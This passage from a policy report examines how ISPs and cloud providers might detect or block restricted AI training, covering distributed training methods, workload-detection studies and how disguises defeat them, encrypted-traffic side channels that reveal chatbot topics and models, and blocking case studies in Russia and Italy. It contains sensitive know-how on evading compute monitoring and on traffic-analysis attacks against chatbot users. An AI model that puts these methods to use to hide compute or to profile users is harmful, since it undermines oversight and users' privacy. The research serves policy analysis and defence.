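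Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tested that last assumption. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is the Google DeepMind method from which much of the later work derives. Each site starts with the same model and trains it alone for a few hundred steps. It then works out how far its parameters have moved. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and begin the next round from the result. With k sites, the average is

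Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

where θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round and θᵢ for site i's parameters at the end. Subtracting Δ from θ would simply average the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one.

The main test of DiLoCo trained a model of 150 million parameters on eight groups of chips. With the groups exchanging updates every 500 steps, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where a lower score means better text prediction. Conventional training with the same amount of data and computing, but an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The tests covered only small models, the largest with 400 million parameters.

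When sites exchange changes rarely, the traffic also comes in bursts. In the 100-billion-parameter example, a site with a 0.32 Gbit/s link would compute for 5,000 seconds and then need another 5,000 to send its changes. If its chips waited, the run would take twice as long. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addresses this by dividing the model into pieces and sending them in turn while the chips keep working. Epoch AI estimates that these methods, combined with 4-bit compression, cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with exchanging everything at every step.

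Google has since tried the approach between its own data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional exchanges. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method reduced the bandwidth needed from 198 Gbit/s to 0.84 Gbit/s.

### The largest runs over the internet

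Smaller organisations have gone further by training models on chips that belong to different people and communicate over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run to produce a finished model. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports a run with more parameters, but his company, Macrocosmos, stopped it after about two days. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards.

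| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Chips and places | Connection | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines over 40 days | hundreds of Mbit/s | 63% of a centralised H100 system |
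| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five US data centers | median 1,322 Mbit/s down, 856 up | about 65% of data-center speed |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant's is the share of time its chips spent computing, and does not measure how much the model learned in that time. Pluralis's compares the tokens processed per unit of computing power. Orion's covers only the training phases, and the system spent a further 18% of its time synchronising.

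Covenant's participants used a method related to DiLoCo. They computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged their changes to the model for 70 seconds on average. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits, and saved the remainder for later rounds. That reduced the data more than 146-fold.

The reported connection speeds don't quite fit these numbers. With 12 bits to mark the position of each change, one participant's update is about 2 gigabytes, which takes 143 seconds to send at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading updates from 19 others at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes. The real connections may have been faster, or the limits may have applied to each chip instead of each participant. If the stated limits had held, the chips would have been busy roughly two-thirds of the time, so training would have been slower but still workable.

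Covenant-72B also performed well for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. Earlier models trained over the internet did much worse. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored 32.7%, and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) judges that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

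Covenant's participants each needed enough memory to hold a full copy of the model. Pluralis and Macrocosmos avoid this by splitting the model into consecutive stages and giving each machine one stage. The machines pass intermediate results along the chain, which would normally take far more bandwidth than the internet offers. Pluralis compresses these results about a hundredfold, and Macrocosmos compresses them 64-fold, from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Orion-100B is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it was trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B received. At its average of 9,000 tokens a second, the system would have needed nearly four years to reach Covenant's total.

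Developers can spread out reinforcement learning too. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and learns from its better attempts. Much of the work is producing the attempts, which separate machines can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI. The machines send back text, which creates little traffic, but they also have to download new copies of the model.

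Cutting off one participant does little to disrupt a run of this kind. Machines joined Pluralis-8B 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued. But the runs rely on some central services. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare, and a single program admits machines to Pluralis's network. A government could pressure the operators of these services without finding every participant's access provider, though a project that lost its storage company could look for another.

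### Comparison with frontier training

By a common estimate, a training run takes 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For Covenant-72B this gives about 4.8 × 10²³. Marin's model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for any one token, so its run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, five times as much. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, take far more. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that models such as xAI's Grok 4 had used about 1,000 times as much computing as the largest training runs over the internet.

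Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle for long. A network that exchanged full 32-bit changes at every step over a 60 Mbit/s connection would need about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Existing compression methods remove most of that difficulty but reduce quality somewhat. Going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is like losing a third of the computing power, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one data center.

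Gathering enough chips is harder. The largest active network Epoch AI found had about a three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data center. Training over the internet had been growing about twentyfold a year and frontier training fivefold, so it would catch up after about five and a half years if both trends lasted. Epoch AI thinks this won't happen this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's could manage a frontier training run, but people bought the Bitcoin hardware because it earned them money.

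Covenant's 160 B200s come to about 5.8 million TPP, less than half the US licence threshold. A Chinese company could rent more than that in one building without a licence. For now, volunteers' chips would add little to what such a company can get through ordinary rentals.

### Cuts and caps on a company's own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects, which have to recruit volunteers, from large companies that train across several of their own clusters. Tencent, which rents chips in Japan and Australia, could in principle train one model across both countries. The US rule counts linked data centers together, but if a customer links data centers run by providers that don't know of each other, the providers may not realise that their data centers should be counted together.

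Disconnecting one site might not stop such a run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) describes a system in which the remaining sites continue when one drops out, and the missing site can catch up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a run divided into eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could drop and replace failed chips. The simulation tested hardware failures, not a government order that keeps a site offline for months. Permanently losing one of eight equal sites would still remove about an eighth of the computing power. Cutting off the program that combines the sites' changes would do more damage, because the sites' copies of the model would then diverge.

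The effect of a cap depends on the training method. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a test in which eight A100 chips trained an 800-million-parameter model and shared the work on each long text. Ordinary training over 300 Mbit/s links was more than 20 times slower than over 100 Gbit/s links and would have taken more than 150 days. With compression, training over the slow links was almost as fast as over the fast ones.

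A cap of 10 Gbit/s would severely slow a 100-billion-parameter run that exchanges 160 Gbit/s, but it would not affect one that has cut its traffic to 80 Mbit/s. To slow the second run, a network operator would have to limit the whole site to the speed of a home connection, or pick out the training traffic from everything else the site sends.

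## What network operators can recognise in the traffic

A network operator trying to recognise one restricted company's encrypted traffic can see only the packets' addresses, sizes and arrival times, and sometimes the name of the destination server. Researchers have used such clues to work out the subject of an encrypted chatbot conversation. There is much less evidence that an operator can use them to find out who rents AI chips and what for.

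### What encryption leaves visible

An address is the best clue when it belongs to a single known machine, but addresses are often shared. Cloud providers commonly put many customers' services behind the same addresses, so an operator that sees a packet going to one of them can't tell which customer it concerns. Mobile networks and some home ISPs also place many subscribers behind one public address because addresses are scarce. The access provider can tell those subscribers apart using its own records, but a backbone operator can't.

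Network operators can sometimes identify the service a computer is connecting to from the server's name. A computer opening a TLS connection usually sends this name unencrypted in its first message. Sending the name allows one machine to host several services. A newer extension, Encrypted Client Hello, encrypts the name, so an observer typically sees only a general one belonging to the hosting company. An engineer logging in to a rented machine would probably use Secure Shell (SSH), the usual protocol for remote administration, which sends no server name.

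Packet sizes survive encryption almost unchanged. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain that TLS as services now use it adds only a small constant:

encrypted size = original size + constant

If one packet is five bytes longer than another, the text inside it is five bytes longer too. The timing and total volume of the traffic also stay visible.

A VPN hides the server's name and the real addresses, and it merges a user's connections into one stream, so an observer has to work out which packets belong together. Packet sizes and timing can still reveal some information about the traffic, and McDonald and Bar Or note that earlier researchers used them to identify websites that people visited through VPNs and Tor. Only the company that leases out a private line can observe the traffic on it, because other ISPs never carry the packets.

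### What the cloud provider can measure

The US licence rule depends on who owns the customer and how many chips the customer uses, and network operators can't see either in the traffic. A customer renting one server may send the same small volume of typed commands as a customer renting three hundred. The cloud provider knows how many servers each customer rents because it bills for them.

According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, billing information and basic technical data on hardware use are probably enough for a provider to tell whether a job is training a large model and how much computing it has consumed. To learn what data a customer trains on, a provider would need access to the customer's code and files.

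| | Access provider | Backbone operator | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Knows its own subscribers | Knows only neighbouring networks | Has a contract and payment details |
| Which site the traffic goes to | Visible without a VPN | Visible without a VPN | Its own site |
| Number of chips in use | Not visible | Not visible | Known |
| Training or other work | No tested method found | No tested method found | Chip readings usually show it |
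| Contents | Encrypted | Encrypted | Depends on the customer's encryption |

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well chip readings distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine of the figures that Nvidia's chips report, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Their program classified 98.2% of the runs correctly and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. They also tried 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference (running a finished model) or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

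A customer that owns its chips could falsify those readings, so other researchers have measured electricity from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Someone would have to install such a probe inside the data center.

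Metering the electricity use of a whole data center might be enough to detect AI training. Training chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, in a cycle of about a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this cycle in a data center's simulated electricity use and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight ways of hiding training they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. In small-scale tests, this required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. The method still needs testing on a real data center, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the detector.

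We found no comparable study using a data center's internet traffic. Recognising training from this traffic is likely to be difficult because the one-second cycle takes place on the cluster's internal network, and the outside connection may be almost idle. Training spread across several sites should be easier to spot, because an ISP could look for regular bursts like those in the Covenant-72B run. But backups also run at regular intervals, and a developer can smooth out the bursts by sending updates continuously.

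Metering can still miss a job that a company splits between providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that cloud customers that appear separate may be one actor.

### Experiments on chatbot traffic

Most experiments on encrypted AI traffic concern chatbots. A chatbot usually sends its answer in pieces as the model produces it, so the packet sizes follow the lengths of the words. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether this pattern reveals what the user asked about.

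Researchers prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to a chatbot 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and used this data to train three kinds of classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to pick out the conversations about money laundering. They repeated the experiment with 28 commercially available models and tested the classifiers on versions of the question that were not in the training data.

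Precision is the share of a classifier's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of targets it finds. McDonald and Bar Or combined them into one score, the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100% is perfect. In their table of results, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, though they give the figure as above 98% in their text. The most resistant model was Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71%.

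Nearly half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% when the observer found only 5–20% of those conversations. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the work, concludes that a government or ISP could reliably identify people asking about sensitive subjects, but warns that the precision figures are projections from limited data.

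That warning deserves more weight than the headline figure. The published percentages fit a test on about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. A precision of 100% would then mean that the classifier raised no false alarms among those 2,343. A single false alarm would correspond to about 4.3 in every 10,000 conversations, and precision at 20% recall would be

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 10,000 ÷ 2,343) ≈ 4.5%

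The published results show the same drop. When the classifiers had to find half the targets, projected precision for four of the models fell from 100% to 10.5%, which is exactly what one false alarm would produce.

Several companies have since made the pattern harder to read. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds random text of varying length to each piece of a reply, and Microsoft adopted the same method. In a test on one model in Microsoft's cloud, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the risk practical, although some models had scored below 92.9% without the fix. Adding fake packets lowered the score for another model by 4.8 points, but this typically requires two to three times as much traffic.

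*NetEcho* (2025), however, calls existing defences ineffective in seven common settings and claims an average success rate of 95% at recovering both the user's questions and the model's answers.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model produced the traffic. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 conversations. Their classifier named the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It was less accurate at identifying which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as writing code or summarising a text. The paper reports this accuracy as 67.4% in the detailed results but 76.7% in the abstract.

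In both experiments, the researchers already knew that the traffic came from a language model. An operator enforcing limits on rented chips would first have to find such traffic. Identifying the model or the topic would then do little to help the operator determine whether a company is restricted, because restricted and unrestricted companies can run the same model and ask it the same questions.

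### From the laboratory to the backbone

Pouryousef and colleagues recorded traffic at the user's end of the connection, where they had practically every packet and knew when each conversation began and ended. A backbone operator carries an enormous number of conversations at once and may see only one direction of each. Large networks also usually keep only summaries of a sample of packets, because storing everything would be too expensive. A summary preserves the approximate volume of traffic but loses most of the detail. In the experiment, the total volume of a reply identified the model only 23% of the time. Most of the information was in the bursts, or runs of packets travelling in the same direction.

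The classifier also had an easier choice than it would on a real network, because every conversation came from a model it had been trained to recognise. Increasing the number of candidate models from five to 20 reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 92%, and a backbone carries traffic from a vast number of services that no one has labelled. Changing how the models were used reduced accuracy more. Adding instructions around the user's prompt cut it from 93.2% to 69.5%. In another test, a classifier had to identify the task a group of cooperating AI programs was working on. It was right 83% of the time when the programs were organised as they had been in its training data, and 52% when they weren't.

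McDonald and Bar Or argue that their results may understate the danger, since an observer could collect more training data and watch the same user repeatedly. They accept that noise on real networks could mean the results overstate it. Repeated observation would help an ISP more with a company renting chips than with someone asking a chatbot one question, because the company may use the same connection for months. The ISP would still need labelled examples of restricted use to learn from, and a company can change how it works.

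### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even a very good detector does badly when its targets are rare. Suppose an ISP has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are restricted users of AI chips, and its detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. These rates are better than anyone has demonstrated for this task. The detector raises

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 correct alerts
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones

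so 95 of 10,094 alerts are correct, or 0.9%. If the ISP blocked everyone it flagged, it would cut off about 105 lawful customers for each restricted one.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for even half the alerts to be correct. The ISP could instead run a second test on the customers it has flagged. If that test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 90 correct alerts and 100 false ones would remain. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, because a film studio whose nightly uploads look like distributed training will look the same the next night.

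Prior intelligence helps far more than a slightly better detector. For example, shipping records or an informant might point to one data center that exchanges traffic with 200 of the ISP's customers, 20 of them restricted. The same detector would then give 19 correct alerts and, on average, 1.8 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be correct.

With only 200 customers to consider, though, the ISP hardly needs the detector. Investigators could look up who owns each company, which the traffic doesn't show anyway. If an informant named the company, they wouldn't need to do even that, because the access provider can find the subscriber in its own records. The main problem is that the ISP's list of 200 would miss customers who reach the data center through a VPN.

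### Privacy law on monitoring

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches. It doesn't normally restrict private companies, but a company that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent, and the Amendment then applies to its searches. In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) considers when a cloud provider would become such an agent.

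American courts use different tests to decide whether a company that carries out a search is acting as a government agent. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Others consider factors including whether the government compelled the search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files for images of child sexual abuse. The law required Google to report any such images it found, but not to search for them.

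Lu applies the same distinction to AI. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on customer checks would also have required cloud providers to report certain foreign training runs they knew about, and Lu thinks this would not have made them government agents. A law that required them to inspect training data could make them government agents, because they don't appear to inspect it for their own reasons.

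Legal protection also depends on the type of information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the phone numbers a person dials, since the caller gives them to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Lower courts have said the same of IP addresses. Lu expects them to treat records of chip use and payment the same way, but to keep protecting customers' encrypted files. What the law protects can change, however. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected records of a mobile phone's location even though the phone company held them, partly because they reveal so much and people can hardly avoid creating them.

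Much of this also applies to ISPs, because the agency tests cover any private company. An ISP already measures traffic for its own purposes, to manage congestion and stop attacks, but it has no obvious business reason to look for AI training. If a law ordered it to scan every customer's traffic for signs of training, a court could well treat the scan as a government search.

The distinction between usage records and content also fits network operators, since *Smith* concerned a phone company. But McDonald and Bar Or's experiment makes it harder to apply, because packet sizes look like usage records yet can reveal what a conversation is about. A customer might cite *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that measuring the heat from a house with a thermal camera was a search. The comparison is imperfect because that decision relied heavily on the special protection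 of the home.

Other parts of Lu's argument don't apply well to ISPs. A cloud provider can say that it monitors customers to enforce its terms of use, and may claim that they consented by accepting those terms. A backbone operator has no contract with the person using the chips, so it can't rely on that person's consent. Lu also argues that forcing a cloud provider to write decryption software would violate its freedom of speech. That objection matters little for an ISP, because it neither holds the keys nor runs the encryption software.

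Lu's point about reports may matter more. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose facts, such as the number of chips a customer used, but apply stricter review when a company has to give a judgement. An ISP could report addresses and traffic volumes as facts, but reporting that a customer is probably training a model would be a judgement, and by the calculation above it could be wrong more than 99% of the time.

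American operators must also follow wiretap and pen-register statutes, which regulate intercepting content and recording addressing data whether or not the Constitution applies. Foreign companies generally can't invoke the Fourth Amendment for property outside the United States, so Spring would have little protection in Singapore. American customers whose traffic passed through the same filter could still object. The operators nearest the chips at Glomfjord are subject to Norwegian law. Norway applies the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of traffic data as well as content.

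## Blocking by internet service providers

An ISP that cannot recognise restricted use of AI chips in its traffic can still block a list of destinations supplied by someone else. ISPs in many countries already block gambling, piracy and news sites this way. They can withhold the DNS answer for a domain name, drop packets sent to an IP address, or cut connections to a listed server name. All of these methods block by name or address, and thousands of companies may share one cloud provider's names and addresses.

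### False or missing DNS answers

An access provider that runs its own resolver can block a domain name without new equipment by adding it to a list in the resolver's software. Many companies and universities already block fraudulent and infected sites this way. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, 2025) checked freely available blocklists against hundreds of millions of real queries from a research and education network, and warned that the lists lack organised oversight.

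The resolver can reply that the name doesn't exist, not reply at all, or give the address of a page that explains the block. Without an explanation, the user sees much the same error as for a mistyped name. The explanatory page often fails to appear because the browser requires proof that it has reached the real site. The ISP can't supply that proof, so the browser warns of a possible attack instead. Plonka notes that ICANN recommended in May 2025 that operators return error codes that tell the user's software about the block.

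Users can avoid a DNS block by switching to another resolver, so some governments have extended their orders to those resolvers. According to *DNS at Risk* (2025), a report by the internet infrastructure trade body i2Coalition, Malaysia's communications regulator told ISPs in September 2024 to redirect queries meant for Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers, but dropped the plan within days after a public outcry. In May 2024, a Paris court ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block pirate sports sites in their public resolvers, and Cisco withdrew its resolver from France. In the United States, the proposed Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act would let courts order some public resolvers to block foreign piracy sites, according to the Congressional Research Service.

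A DNS block on a domain affects everything under that domain. In 2011, US authorities seized mooo.com, which many unrelated people used to host their own sites, and mistakenly took down more than 84,000 lawful subdomains. Blocks aimed at other services can also affect AI services. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) describes a two-week test of more than 59,000 Russian resolvers in April 2024. The test found no nationwide block on any of the names tested, but TransTeleCom, one of Russia's largest ISPs, continuously blocked the page for Meta's Llama models. Russia had banned Facebook and Instagram two years earlier, and the researchers expected the ban to cover Llama's page because it is part of Meta's website.

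ISPs also apply the same list differently. When the European Union (EU) imposed sanctions on Russian media, ISPs in every member state blocked at least some of the sites, according to *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024). In Slovenia, however, tests often found blocks on the first sites the EU listed but none on those it added later. Austrian ISPs began blocking certain sites months after German ISPs did.

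A DNS block on a cloud provider would mainly affect the web page where customers sign in to rent and manage machines. Customers usually all reach that page through the same domain name, so blocking it would hinder every customer who subscribes to the ISP. A company with a negotiated lease might hardly be affected, because its engineers can connect to their machines by numeric address, without a DNS lookup.

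### Dropping traffic to an address

To block an IP address, an ISP configures its routers to discard packets sent to that address. Operators already use this function against attacks, so most of the work is keeping the list of blocked addresses accurate. The user's connection never completes, usually without an explanation. Changing DNS resolvers makes no difference, because the packets still carry the blocked address. The block fails if the service moves to a new address or the user connects through an intermediary such as a VPN.

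Blocklists often contain ranges of addresses. An address in version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), the older version still in wide use, is 32 bits long. A range whose addresses all share the same first n bits contains

2^(32 − n) addresses

A range contains 256 addresses if they share their first 24 bits, and about 4.2 million if they share only the first 10. One short entry can therefore cover a large part of a cloud provider's network.

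The damage to other services depends on how many of them use the blocked addresses. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared five security blocklists with DNS records and found that almost half of the listed addresses hosted only one domain. Blocking an address can therefore be quite precise. But content delivery networks (CDNs) such as Cloudflare's, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, may serve thousands of sites from one address.

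A cloud provider may have both dedicated and shared addresses. A rented machine often has its own public address during the rental, and a cluster as large as the one at Glomfjord may have a whole range. Blocking these would affect few other customers. The provider's sign-in pages, storage and many of its customers' websites are more likely to share addresses, and an ISP can't reliably tell from outside which addresses are shared. The provider also reuses addresses when rentals end, so a blocklist entry that was accurate will later block an innocent customer unless someone removes it.

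### Filtering by server name

An ISP can also install equipment that reads the server name in the first message of a TLS connection. If the name is on a blocklist, the equipment discards the packets or sends the user's computer a forged instruction to close the connection. The user usually sees a browser error. This method costs more than the others because the equipment has to inspect many connections and keep up as traffic grows, but it can block one website without blocking others at the same IP address.

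The accuracy of filtering by domain name depends on how carefully the ISP matches names. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes research on Russia's slowing of Twitter, in which the filter matched any name ending in "twitter.com", including the unrelated throttletwitter.com. Filtering also fails when a VPN hides the name. If Encrypted Client Hello hides it, the ISP has to either let the connection through or block every site behind the hosting company's general name.

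This method could distinguish between two customers' websites that share an address at a cloud provider, but not between customers who use the same sign-in page, because they all connect to the provider's own server name. It also misses engineers who log in over SSH, which sends no server name. An ISP could block all SSH connections to the provider, but that would lock out the administrators of every business that rents machines there.

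| | DNS answer | IP address | Server name |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ISP changes | A list in its resolver | A list in its routers | Adds inspection equipment |
| What the user sees | An error, a warning or a notice | A connection that never completes | A broken connection |
| Common evasion | Another resolver | A new address or an intermediary | A hidden name or an intermediary |
| Who else loses access | Others under the same name | Others at the same address | Others under the same or a similar name |
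| SSH login to a known address | Unaffected | Blocked | Unaffected |

### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

Russia's block on the messaging service Telegram shows what can happen when a blocked service moves to a large cloud provider. Telegram had refused to give the Russian security services access to users' encrypted messages, and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing a court-ordered ban on 16 April 2018.

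Roskomnadzor first told ISPs to block only Telegram's own addresses, according to Meduza (2018). After Telegram moved some of its traffic to Amazon's cloud, Roskomnadzor blocked hundreds of thousands of Amazon addresses, then more than a million of Google's. By 17 April, almost 16 million addresses were blocked. Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018) reported that blocking just 18 Google and Amazon sub-networks had made more than 15 million addresses unreachable. *Massive IP blockings in Russia*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, explained that the cloud ranges were blocked because they hosted intermediaries that people used to get round the ban.

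Many Russian businesses depended on the 16 million blocked addresses, although these made up only about 0.4% of all possible IPv4 addresses. A human rights group received 73 complaints in 24 hours from online shops, taxi services, language schools and other sites hosted on Amazon's cloud. By 26 April the blacklist had grown to almost 18 million addresses and had disrupted hundreds of unrelated services, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). Roskomnadzor had asked Amazon and Google for help, but its contact with Amazon had not yet produced "positive results".

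Telegram remained fairly easy to use. Roskomnadzor gradually cut the blacklist to about 650,000 addresses and lifted the ban in June 2020, when Telegram had about 30 million Russian users, up from 15 million in April 2018, according to Riddle's *Informational policy*. The block did not stop Telegram's growth, but this doesn't show that the ban attracted users, because Telegram's own figures for users worldwide also doubled over roughly the same period, from 200 million to 400 million. Roskomnadzor said it lifted the ban because Telegram's founder was willing to help against terrorism. Fortune (2020) noted that he had offered in 2018 to hand over terrorist suspects' addresses and phone numbers.

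A data center can't move its chips as easily as Telegram moved its traffic, but its users could reach the chips through an intermediary in Amazon's or Google's cloud. An ISP told to stop this would have to choose, as Russia's ISPs did, between leaving the intermediary alone and blocking it along with any businesses that shared its address range.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

The most detailed measurements of overblocking come from Italy's system for blocking illegal sports streams. Under a 2023 law, copyright holders submit domain names and IP addresses through a platform called Piracy Shield, and ISPs must block them within 30 minutes. The communications regulator, AGCOM, runs the platform but does not check requests before ISPs act on them.

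AGCOM doesn't publish the blocklist, so for *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues started from a leaked list. They checked it against two websites where people can look up individual entries, one run by AGCOM and the other by an Italian ISP. They confirmed that ISPs had been told to block 10,918 IPv4 addresses between February 2024 and June 2025, and that 10,766 of these were still on the list. They then searched DNS records for websites that depended on a listed address or name but weren't listed themselves.

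Sommese and colleagues found 7,114 such websites, of which 1,931 responded when contacted. They inspected these by hand and classified 617 as streaming sites and 510 as unrelated to streaming, but could not classify the other 804. The 510 included a car mechanic, an accountant, several shops and a nunnery. They treat the number as a minimum because they could not see every website and did not test other services, such as email.

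Address blocks caused 508 of the 510 cases, through 131 addresses, about 1.2% of those still on the list. Blocking most of the other addresses had no visible effect on unrelated sites, which fits the finding that many addresses host only one domain. This suggests that an ISP could avoid much of the damage by checking who else uses an address before blocking it, although Piracy Shield's 30-minute deadline leaves little time to check.

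Old entries also harmed legitimate businesses. At least 24% of the listed addresses were in ranges that their owners leased out, so an address could pass from a pirate to a legitimate business. Sommese and colleagues found 250 blocked addresses that new companies had since leased. One had gone to a Portuguese hosting company, which lost email contact with its Italian customers and asked for a replacement without knowing why the old address had failed. On average, affected sites stayed blocked for about 320 days. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, with a limit of five days, but they first have to discover the block.

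Some errors affected far more people. In February 2024, a block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy, according to Sommese and colleagues. The i2Coalition says that the address supported over 42 million domains. The figures may count different things, and the smaller one is the safer measure of lost access. In October 2024, a copyright holder submitted a name that Google Drive and YouTube depend on, and both services were down in Italy for hours. For a time, the blocklist also included an address that Telecom Italia used to tell people that a site was blocked.

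The pirates appear to have moved to new addresses. Sommese and colleagues had address histories for 6,630 blocked names, and 4,039 of them (61%) later pointed to at least one new address that was not on the blocklist. Some of these changes may have been unrelated to the blocking. About half of the blocked addresses no longer responded, which also fits with streamers having left them.

The blocks' effect on viewers is less clear. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reports on an early study by Italian researchers with more favourable results. Sommese and colleagues cite a study of an older Dutch block on The Pirate Bay, which found no change in the share of the population using the site. Both results could be right, because a live match is worth little an hour later, while someone looking for a film can try again the next day.

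Italy's Piracy Shield has continued to grow. By January 2026, it had disabled over 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 IP addresses, according to Pekic (2026).

### What Italians did when ChatGPT became unavailable

There is less evidence on how people respond when an AI service becomes unavailable. In April 2023, after Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT's use of personal data, OpenAI closed the chatbot to users in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI, rather than ISPs, cut off access, but users had similar reasons to look for a way around the restriction.

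*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52.2 points on the first working day after the ban, on an index where 100 is the busiest day in the period. The average increase over the working week was 20.6 points. The index does not measure the share of people who searched. The number of people connecting to Tor through unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by roughly 10%, while the number using ordinary entry points barely changed. None of these figures shows how many people went on to use ChatGPT.

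The same study compared programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France, using records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half in the first two working days. Total activity did not measurably change, and releases recovered within the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had probably lost time looking for a way round the ban.

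Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and reached a different result. Experienced programmers' overall output did not systematically change. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, perhaps because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately afterward.

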